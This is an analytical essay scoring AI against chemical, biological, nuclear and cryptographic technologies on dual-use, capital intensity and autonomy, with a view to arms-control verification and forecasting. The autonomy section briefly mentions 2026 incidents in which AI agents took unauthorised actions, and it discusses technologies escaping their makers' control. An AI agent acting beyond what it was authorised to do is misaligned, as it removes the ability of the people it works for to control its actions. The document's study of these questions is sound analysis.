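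Negotiators took more than a decade to reach this arrangement, and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory on-site inspections only in 1987. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies eventually agreed because they were already used to domestic inspections and, as a mature industry, had few secrets that would help a competitor.

A data centre resembles a multi-purpose chemical plant. Both are large sites that a government can require owners to register, and outsiders can't tell what is happening inside. But a chemist can identify sarin from a sample, and no comparable test shows whether a general-purpose model is for civilian or military use. Regulators could list models by what they can do, such as finding flaws in software, but a network's defenders need that ability as much as its attackers do. AI companies also have far more valuable secrets to protect than chemical companies had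 in the 1990s.

### Biotechnology has the same people and equipment on both sides

Biotechnology is harder to inspect because knowing what a laboratory has made may not reveal why. Researchers may grow the same pathogen to develop a vaccine, prepare a defence against an attack, or make a weapon. They use much of the same equipment for all three, and from the 1990s it became small enough for remote monitoring to miss.

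The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but its drafters deliberately left out verification. The United States saw little military value in these weapons and had already decided to give up its own, so it expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add verification but gave up in the early 2000s.

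Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the later talks failed not only because of the technology but also because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Daley thinks the difficulty of telling the uses apart made those disputes harder to settle, which is a weaker claim than saying it doomed the talks.

AI shares biotechnology's main difficulty, which is that civilian skills carry over to military work. Engineers who train a commercial model have most of the skills needed to train a military one, just as microbiologists who study outbreaks learn methods that a weapons programme could use. Defensive and offensive work also overlap in both fields, and companies in both are still making discoveries they want to keep secret.

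Training a frontier model is harder to hide than dangerous biological work, because it takes a large building and a great deal of electricity, while a laboratory can do the biological work in a small room. In another way, AI is harder to control than biotechnology. A general-purpose model that analyses satellite images for farmers may need little adaptation before an army can use it, whereas a weapons programme that has a pathogen still has serious difficulty turning it into a weapon and delivering it.

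### Nuclear inspections reveal less, and cyber weapons look the same

Inspectors can visit nuclear plants without learning much about a country's non-nuclear forces. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks their civilian facilities. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they worried only about secrets related to nuclear technology. Inspections could also benefit West Germany by showing Moscow that the country wasn't secretly building a bomb.

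An inspection of a large data centre could reveal much more, because the same machines may run a bank's software, a laboratory's experiments and an intelligence agency's analysis. In this respect, AI is closer to cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe rate as highly integrated in both the civilian economy and the armed forces. Attackers and defenders both use Nmap, a free program that scans networks for weak points, and a bank's security team may want the latest attack tools to test its own systems. In 1996, American and Russian delegations discussed banning cyber weapons, without success. In 2021, United Nations members agreed on norms for state-sponsored attacks, but the norms are not binding and nobody verifies compliance.

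Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. In 2023, they predicted that any signs of military use would be hidden in a system's opaque source code. For general-purpose models, even full access to the code might not reveal military use, because the same weights can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, depending on what the user asks for.

They suggest that states limit what people do with AI instead of who may have it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach to chemical and biological weapons. It prohibited their use in war, which other countries could observe, but left states free to produce them. The drawback is that a government can respond only after someone has broken the rule.

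### Export controls couldn't contain encryption

Cryptography isn't in Vaynman and Volpe's dataset, but their four features are easy to apply to it. An algorithm that protects a bank transfer can also protect a military order, so the civilian and military versions have no physical differences and need no conversion. Both can run on ordinary computers. Civilian and military development diverged while intelligence agencies had most of the expertise. That changed after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Cryptography therefore has low distinguishability and, today, high integration.

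American export controls were already under strain by the early 1990s. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which spread over the internet. Opponents of the controls printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. When the graduate student Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, the State Department told him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution.

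The government had also tried to control encryption through hardware. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt calls and data but let the police decode them with a court order. Civil liberties groups, technology companies and scientists objected, and people who distrusted the chip could use encryption software instead. The government abandoned the idea in 1996.

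Encryption controls failed because anyone with the software could copy it almost for free, and its developer couldn't recall the copies. The same is true of released model weights. But an encryption algorithm can be short enough to print on a T-shirt and runs on a cheap computer, while a frontier model is a huge file that needs powerful hardware. Reproducing a model from a published description also requires training one. A hardware rule for AI would therefore be harder to avoid than the Clipper Chip was, at least until the weights are public. Bernstein's legal argument may not apply to weights, since a list of billions of numbers is less obviously speech than code that programmers read and discuss.

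### Data centres before release, copied weights after it

Some recent writers compare AI with technologies that inspectors can monitor, while others think AI is already too easy to copy. Daley thinks training is the best stage to monitor for now. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power and a concentrated supply chain, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every run above a set amount of computation. Each would get warning of what the other was doing, and both could continue developing AI. He assumes that both governments want such warning, but acknowledges that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would not.

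*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) takes the opposing view, arguing that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. A few companies, including TSMC in manufacturing and Nvidia in design, dominate advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of these chips to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. Developers also have commercial reasons to distribute their models widely. If open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, countries have less need for restricted chips.

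These arguments are partly about different things, the machinery behind a model and the model itself. Before release, a frontier model depends on machinery that a government can find and count, as it can a nuclear or chemical plant. Once anyone can download the weights, controlling the model is more like controlling PGP. Theft of the weights could have the same effect without a release. Daley accepts this limit, noting that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

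The smuggling evidence also counts more against export controls than against monitoring. It shows that governments struggle to keep chips out of a country, but under monitoring, a country that has agreed to declare its large training runs would report on chips it already has. Smuggled chips would still be a problem for monitoring if the country hid them in an undeclared data centre.

Better algorithms threaten both approaches, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Suppose this amount halves every h months, a capability needs C units of computation today, and the agreement covers runs above T units. Developers can then reach the capability without crossing the threshold after

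h × log₂(C/T) months.

If the capability needs eight times the threshold today, the agreement covers it for three years if h is 12 months, but for only nine months if h is 3. These numbers are illustrative, but the two sides would need to estimate both the current requirement and h. A limit on training would also miss improvements that a developer makes by giving a finished model more computation when it responds.

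### Measuring a training run doesn't reveal its purpose

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not let inspectors determine whether a model is civilian or military. Allied inspectors had a similar problem in Germany after the First World War, when they had to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons. Many factories could make both civilian goods and weapons, and one firm disguised its artillery production as railway work. Daley's proposed agreement would cover every large training run, whatever its purpose, so it could succeed even if civilian and military AI remained just as hard to tell apart.

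Closer monitoring could help inspectors learn more about a run but would also expose more secrets. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could expand its computing power. The inspected country may then share less, which increases doubt about cheating and makes the other side demand more access. Daley therefore wants systems that prove compliance without exposing anything else, but he describes their ability to withstand a hostile state as conjecture.

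Governments would also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came directly from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

### Anchors and scores

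The dual-use score leaves out integration, which would count some features twice, because generality already covers range of uses and capital intensity covers cost. How deadly the military use is belongs under destructive ceiling. The anchors are:

- **0**: The technology has no ordinary civilian counterpart.
- **1**: Outside observers can usually tell the uses apart.
- **2**: Inspectors can tell them apart by measuring a few known materials and keeping track of them.
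- **3**: Inspectors often need to take samples and check what a multi-purpose plant is making.
- **4**: The same object or activity often serves both uses, and only the user's intention separates them.

| Technology | Dual use | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | The same current can power a hospital or an arms factory |
| Internet | 4 | The same network carries civilian and military data |
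| Nuclear technology | 2 | Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium |
| Biotechnology | 4 | Vaccine and weapons research can use the same pathogens and equipment |
| Cryptography | 4 | The same algorithm protects any message |
| Industrial chemistry | 3 | Samples identify warfare agents, but many plants can switch products |
| AI, low scoring | 4 | The same weights serve both uses |
| AI, high scoring | 4 | The same weights serve both uses |

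These scores are finer than Vaynman and Volpe's ratings, which treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology as equally hard to distinguish. The earlier table of dates followed their rating and gave nuclear technology a 4. With these anchors it scores 2 for both 1960 and 2026, so its profile changes by 3 points between 1945 and 1960 instead of 5. A rater could dispute the 2, because a stockpile of plutonium could fuel either a reactor or a bomb. Keeping the 4 would bring nuclear technology 2 points closer to AI.

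AI's score of 4 applies to general-purpose models. A model trained only to recognise tanks on radar could score lower, because its purpose would be clear from its training data. The score for general-purpose models should be reviewed if someone demonstrates a reliable way to tell civilian training runs from military ones. Until then, AI has the same score on this attribute as electricity, the internet, biotechnology and cryptography, and differs from industrial chemistry by 1 point and from nuclear technology by 2.

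## Scoring capital intensity against the Manhattan Project, Apollo and chip fabrication

Governments can monitor large training runs only while those runs need expensive machinery, so a rater must also work out what AI costs. The usual yardsticks are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Estimates of AI's cost range from about a fiftieth of the Manhattan Project's to more than 20 times as much, depending on which figure for AI a writer picks.

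### Four costs that are easy to confuse

- **Total programme cost**: everything a project spends from start to finish.
- **Peak share of GDP**: a project's spending in its most expensive year, divided by the size of the national economy.
- **Cost of reaching the frontier**: the least that one actor must spend to match the best existing version.
- **Cost of copying or using the result**: what an actor pays once someone else has done the development.

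A drug company might spend a billion dollars developing a medicine that a rival can copy for a few million and a patient can buy for ten dollars. Someone who saw only the development cost might conclude that only the rich could afford the medicine.

A capital intensity score should be based on either the cost of reaching the frontier or the cost of copying and using the technology. The other two measures reflect what someone chose to spend, which can be far more than a later actor needs to. For example, the Manhattan Project built uranium plants at Oak Ridge and plutonium plants at Hanford because its managers didn't know which route would work, but a country that started later could choose one.

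### The figures in 2026 dollars

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate, which covered spending only through 1944, was about $148 million. Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973. In the same report, the totals in 2008 dollars are $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo. American prices have risen by roughly half since 2008.

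Manhattan Project: $2.2 billion × 10 × 1.5 = $33 billion

Apollo: $19.4 billion × 5.05 × 1.5 = $147 billion

Spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of American GDP. Apollo's peak was $3.0 billion in fiscal year 1966, when GDP was about $750 billion. For 2026, a rater can take the 2024 GDP of about $29.2 trillion and add 5% a year to get $32.2 trillion. The true figure may be a little higher, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 6.2% for that quarter, before adjusting for inflation. An error of a trillion dollars would change the AI percentage below by less than a tenth of a point.

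Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the largest investors in AI. Their own forecasts of capital spending for the year total $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

$730 billion / $32,200 billion = 2.3% of GDP

The other figures are each for a single chip plant, data centre or training run. The chipmaker TSMC said in April 2024 that three plants in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Its larger plan of March 2025, $165 billion for six plants plus packaging and research facilities, implies at most $27.5 billion per plant. *The finances of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives an estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for the training run of OpenAI's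 GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not confirmed that estimate.

| Item | What the figure covers | Cost in 2026 dollars | Peak yearly share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Whole programme, 5 years | $33 billion | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| Apollo | Whole programme, 14 years | $147 billion | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| Leading-edge chip plant | One plant in Arizona | $22–28 billion | – | TSMC |
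| Frontier training run | Final run of GPT-6 Astra | $0.5–1 billion | – | Infobae |
| Large AI data centre | One gigawatt, up-front cost | $38 billion | – | Epoch AI |
| Four largest AI investors | Capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% | Fitzgerald |

One large data centre therefore costs slightly more than the whole Manhattan Project did, though the American economy is far larger than it was in the 1940s. A programme that took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year would spend $129 billion that year at today's GDP. Each of the four companies expects to spend more than that in 2026, from $135–145 billion at Meta to $220 billion at Amazon.

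These forecasts totaled at least $640 billion in January and $720–745 billion in July. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount because suppliers delivered capacity late. The choice of companies affects the total more than these October revisions do. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and reaches a total of up to $828 billion.

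### Why 2.3% of GDP can be too high or too low

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal and one customer, the American government. The AI figure combines spending by competing private companies that duplicate much of each other's work, and nobody could direct all their money at one target. Much of what they build will also earn income from customers for years.

Some of this spending isn't for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power for everything from payroll to video streaming, and Amazon also builds warehouses. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* relays a New York Times report that most of the four companies' spending goes to AI, but doesn't give an exact share. It is still fairly safe to conclude that AI takes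 a larger share of the economy than Manhattan or Apollo did, because that would be true even if AI accounted for only a fifth of the total. Some of the money goes to sites outside the United States, but probably not enough to change that conclusion.

The 2.3% figure is too low in other ways. The Manhattan total includes wages and running costs, while capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity. The figure also leaves out companies such as Oracle, the chip plants, and everything Chinese firms spend. Leases can keep more spending out of the figure. For example, Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and then rent them, so other investors will put up most of the money. Alphabet reported $924 billion in commitments for future purchases, over four times its capital budget for 2026.

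Spending as a share of GDP can also fall quickly. Funding for Manhattan and Apollo dropped soon after its peak. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI investors to announce a spending cut within six months. Such a cut would change the comparison with Apollo, but it would not make a frontier model cheaper for a newcomer to build.

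### What one developer needs to reach the frontier

The price of a training run seems the obvious measure of a newcomer's costs. Infobae's estimate of that price assumes that OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour.

Low: 100,000 × 24 × 90 × $2.50 = $540 million

High: 100,000 × 24 × 120 × $3.50 = $1,008 million

This method may overstate the cost, because large developers own their chips or rent them on private terms. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that public rental prices gave costs about twice as high, on average, as a detailed estimate of hourly computing costs. If Astra's chips sit in Nvidia racks that each hold 72 chips and draw 140 kilowatts, 100,000 of them need about 194 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of owning and running a data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, so 90 to 120 days would cost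 $410–540 million. The two estimates overlap only at about $540 million.

But the final run needs a data centre, and at Epoch AI's prices, 194 megawatts of capacity costs about $7.4 billion to build. A developer can rent the data centre from a company that pays to build it, as OpenAI does with Oracle. The developer also has to pay for many experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. If that ratio still holds, a run costing $0.5–1 billion implies $5–10 billion of computing for research and development. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from one company in one year.

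In the 2024 study, Epoch AI found that researchers' pay made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, compared with 47–67% for hardware and 2–6% for energy.

A follower can avoid some of the spending on experiments. A company that learns which methods worked can repeat them without paying for the failures, just as a later nuclear programme could skip the Manhattan Project's second route. Epoch AI thinks that a competitor could replicate results for a fraction of the original cost. By then, though, the leaders will probably have a better model, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier, rather than copy, has to pay for its own experiments.

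It also means buying new equipment repeatedly. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and they account for about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, more than the whole Manhattan Project cost. That spending covers serving customers as well as research, so it is well above the minimum for building a model.

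The same model can have a different capital cost in two countries. A developer doesn't need its own chip plant if it can buy chips, but a country that has lost access to foreign chips needs a plant costing tens of billions to reach the frontier, along with the skills to run it, which are harder to buy than the plant itself.

### The frontier gets dearer while each capability gets cheaper

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which adjusts Epoch AI's data for inflation, the most expensive training run in July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, a doubling every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, using rental prices, found faster growth of 2.6 times a year, which would have produced a 24-fold increase over the same period. Total budgets are growing faster than the cost of single runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing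 is rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, while its *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months.

The price of using a model of any given ability has fallen fast. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that such prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold, so one number shouldn't be quoted for all of AI. In October 2026, Meta forecast to investors that its Muse model would become more than ten times as cost-efficient within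 a year.

Access to the best model has hardly become cheaper. At launch, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists Astra at $10 and $50. These are small sums for one customer. A million tokens is about 1,500 pages, so having Astra read a 300-page report and write 15 pages about it costs roughly $2.50, plus the charge for whatever the model writes while working out its answer.

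The cost of training a model of fixed ability falls too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. If that pace continues, the cost of matching a model t years from now is

C × 2^(−1.5t)

where C is what it costs today. A run that costs $0.5–1 billion in 2026 would cost $22–44 million in 2029, even if chips got no cheaper. If the frontier keeps doubling, its own runs would by then cost $4–8 billion. The gap between the two would be about 180-fold. Both trends could easily change, but a rater who extrapolates only one of them will conclude either that AI is becoming a monopoly or that anyone will soon be able to build it.

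Small groups may never need to train such a model, since they can download open-weight models that are less capable than the leading ones. These can also be much cheaper to run than frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Who acquires a technology depends on more than its cost. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which explains the spread of military innovations through two factors. The first is *financial intensity*, or how much an innovation costs, which is usually lower if the equipment also has commercial uses. The second is how much an armed force has to change its organisation to adopt the innovation, including its training, career paths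 and idea of what it is for.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads quickly to almost anyone who wants it | Spreads to groups that can reorganise, often new ones (suicide bombing) |
| High cost | Spreads to rich states, including established powers (nuclear weapons) | Spreads to very few (aircraft carrier fleets) |

Suicide bombing is cheap, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA, which already had established methods and specialists, didn't adopt it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to reorganize. Britain built the first ones, but the United States and Japan went further in building their fleets around them.

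The theory makes different predictions for building AI and using it. Building a frontier model belongs in the high-cost row, so only a few rich companies and states should be able to do it. Power supply narrows the field further. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, although such countries could still supply a few gigawatt-scale sites. But a developer doesn't have to start out rich. Anthropic's computing budget in 2023 was about 1% of its present one, and investors and customers have paid for most of the increase.

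Using AI is cheap, so organisational change should matter more than money. A fraudster who wants more convincing emails has nothing to reorganise and can start today, but an army that wants AI to plan its operations, or a hospital that wants it to plan its operating theatres, has to reorganise first. Under the theory, small groups and young organisations should therefore often get more out of AI than large ones with bigger budgets. Horowitz made a related argument in 2018. He expected militaries to find it hard to keep a lead in AI applications that draw on commercial technology, and easier in purely military ones.

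Nuclear weapons show a limit of the theory. Germany and Japan could afford them but rely on an American security guarantee instead, while North Korea built them despite being poor. Horowitz allows for this, since his theory includes alliances as an alternative to adoption. A forecaster can infer from a high capital intensity score that fewer actors could build a technology, but can infer little about which of them will want to.

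None of the six attributes directly scores organisational change. Diffusion speed captures part of it, because the slow clock for deep use measures how long organisations take to adapt. A forecaster who wants to predict which armed forces or companies will gain most from AI should add organisational change as a separate attribute.

### Anchors and scores

The score depends on what an actor has to spend to run the technology for itself, without buying the service from someone else. By this rule, electricity gets its score from power stations and lines instead of lamps. Each level allows for costs 100 times higher than the one below, in 2026 dollars:

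- **0**: up to $10,000
- **1**: up to $1 million
- **2**: up to $100 million
- **3**: up to $10 billion
- **4**: more than $10 billion

The entries for the older technologies are rough judgements about a typical operator.

| Technology | Capital intensity | What the actor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3 | Power stations and lines for a city |
| Internet | 2 | Cables and equipment for a regional network |
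| Nuclear technology | 4 | Reactors and a fuel cycle |
| Biotechnology | 1 | A small, well-equipped laboratory |
| Cryptography | 0 | An ordinary computer |
| Industrial chemistry | 2 | A multi-purpose plant |
| AI, low scoring | 2 | Hardware to run and adapt an open-weight model |
| AI, high scoring | 4 | Research, staff and data centres for a frontier model |

AI's low score applies to an organisation that downloads a model's weights. One of the 72-chip racks, with its share of the building, costs about $5.3 million at Epoch AI's prices and has enough memory for a very large model. A smaller model would need much less hardware. A forecast about customers who only rent an agent should use the score of 1 from the earlier table of units.

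AI scores high only if the rater counts everything a developer needs. A rater who counted only Astra's final run would give AI a 3. Adding salaries, $5–10 billion of computing for research and a $7.4 billion data centre takes the total past $10 billion, unless the developer rents the machines and spends near the bottom of that range on research computing.

Nuclear technology scored 3 for 2026 in the earlier table of dates because enrichment had become cheaper. It scores 4 here because a national programme that includes power reactors still costs well over $10 billion. A state that wanted only a small enrichment plant and a few bombs could spend less, so 3 remains the better score when studying such states.

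With the low score, AI matches the internet and industrial chemistry on capital intensity and is 2 points from both nuclear technology and cryptography. With the high score, it matches nuclear technology and is 4 points from cryptography, the largest difference the scale allows.

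## Scoring autonomy

Autonomy is how much a technology does by itself once it is running. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as a property of how people deploy a system, separate from how capable the system is. For example, a company can let a poor model send emails without approval, or make an excellent one wait for approval before each email.

Autonomy also differs from generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents on four separate dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. One of its examples is Waymo's self-driving car, which can cross a city without a driver but can't do any other job. Another is ChatGPT-3.5, which could discuss almost any subject but did nothing until someone typed a message.

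### Two scales and a thermostat

The best-known automation scale has ten levels and comes from a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The US Federal Aviation Administration included a version in its design standard, in a chapter called *Automation* (2003). From lowest to highest, the levels are:

1. The system offers no help.
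2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It acts once the user approves.
6. It gives the user a limited time to veto an action.
7. It acts and then informs the user.
8. It acts and informs the user only on request.
9. It acts and informs the user only if its own rules call for it.
10. It acts without human intervention.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role:

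1. **Operator**: The user plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator**: Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant**: The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver**: The agent needs the user only when it gets stuck or wants to take a consequential action.
5. **Observer**: The user can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

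An agent can handle the same request at different levels of autonomy, even with the same model and tools. For example, a user might ask for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

The table places four systems on both scales. These placements are judgements.

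| System | Older scale (1–10) | Feng and colleagues (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 10 | 5 |
| Autopilot holding a course | 7 | 4 |
| Chatbot without tools | 4 | 1 |
| Long-running coding agent | 5 with approvals, 7 without | 2 with approvals, 4 without |

The thermostat scores highest because both scales mainly measure how much a system involves people, and nobody approves each decision to turn the heating on or off. They don't measure how much the system has to work out. The thermostat would score lowest under a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). On this definition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning, and a thermostat's designer settled its response to every temperature in advance.

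A useful score has to take account of both. The anchors are:

- **0**: It follows commands or keeps to a setting.
- **1**: It finds its own targets, spreads or composes answers, but doesn't plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal.
- **2**: It plans and carries out several steps with a person working alongside it.
- **3**: It works through long tasks and needs a person mainly to approve important actions.
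- **4**: It works through long tasks without needing approval, although people may be able to watch and stop it.

The thermostat and the autopilot score 0, and the chatbot scores 1. The coding agent scores from 2 to 4, depending on how its user has set it up. Autonomy scores don't depend on how many different jobs a system can do, because generality already covers that.

### Older technologies that act by themselves

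Automatic control systems are the oldest candidates. They include thermostats, autopilots, airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the last three as cases where a person has no time to intervene. Automatic control systems act without asking, as AI agents do, but they score 0 because they have one fixed function and no plan. A rater who gave them a 1 would have a reason to raise the scores of power grids, reactors, chemical plants and internet routers, which all rely on automatic control.

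A 1 is easier to justify for homing weapons. Verplank noted in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* that unmanned submersibles without a cable had been limited to simple routes, either programmed in advance or led towards a target. During the Second World War, navies used torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. After launch, such a torpedo could turn towards a vessel the crew had not chosen. A coding agent also responds to things its user did not foresee, but unlike the torpedo, which could only keep following the noise, it can change its approach when something fails.

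The Morris worm is closer to AI agents because it was software. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in November 1988, and it copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It multiplied much faster than he had intended and made thousands of machines nearly unusable. The worm shows that a program can do serious damage that its author didn't intend, even after the author has lost control of it. But it scores only 1 because all it could do was spread, and it had no way of finding a new approach when administrators worked out how to block it.

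Engineered organisms also spread beyond their makers' control. In 2003, a herbicide-resistant grass escaped from field trials in Oregon, and it was still growing wild there years later. Living things feed, reproduce and evolve, so they can develop traits that nobody designed. However, nobody can give the grass a new task. Biotechnology also scores 1 because of these organisms. A rater who considered only products such as insulin, which engineered microbes make in closed tanks, would give biotechnology a 0.

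Unlike these technologies, an AI agent can take a goal stated in ordinary language, work out the steps, notice when one has failed and try another. The same agent can do this in a web browser or in a company's accounts. But unlike the worm and the grass, an agent doesn't usually reproduce, and it usually stops working when nobody pays for its computing.

### How long agents work without help

The most detailed evidence on how people use agents comes from Anthropic, which timed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The rise was smooth across model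 releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool more or given it harder tasks.

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether anyone was watching during uninterrupted turns.

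Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is one action, such as running a program or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for highly complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff checked the work later, so supervision may be more common than these figures indicate.

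In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This shows heavy use, but is weak evidence of how much of the work anyone supervised.

METR's time horizons suggest that models can do much longer tasks than these turns imply, but they measure how long the tasks would take a person, and the tests have no real-world consequences. Anthropic concludes from the contrast that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle. However, the time horizons are based on a 50% success rate, so users may have good reason to keep checking.

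*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, such as Claude Code. It covers only products that could do most of a task independently, with at least level 2 autonomy on the scale of Feng and colleagues. It therefore shows that such agents are now ordinary commercial products, but it does not measure what share of AI use is autonomous. The researchers relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had safety evaluations specific to them. Developers have also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions.

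### The near-empty column

Biotechnology scores 1 for autonomy, and the other five comparison technologies score 0. If AI scores *a*, this attribute adds *a* points to AI's distance from each of the five and |*a* − 1| points to its distance from biotechnology.

| AI's autonomy score | Added distance from biotechnology | Added distance from each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

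Biotechnology ends up one point closer to AI than the other technologies do, whether AI is scored as a chatbot or as an independent agent. The choice therefore doesn't affect how the older technologies rank by similarity to AI. A higher autonomy score makes AI less similar to all of them.

Forecasters also can't use the column to get a useful base rate for how often highly autonomous technologies escape control, because no past case scores 3 or 4. They could add computer worms and homing torpedoes, but these score only 1, and their history is weak evidence about systems that plan.

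### Autonomy as a setting

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can use the same model to build an agent at any of their five levels. They propose *autonomy certificates*. An outside body would test an agent and set the highest level at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool. Similarly, the FAA's standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting an action, which is level 4 on its scale.

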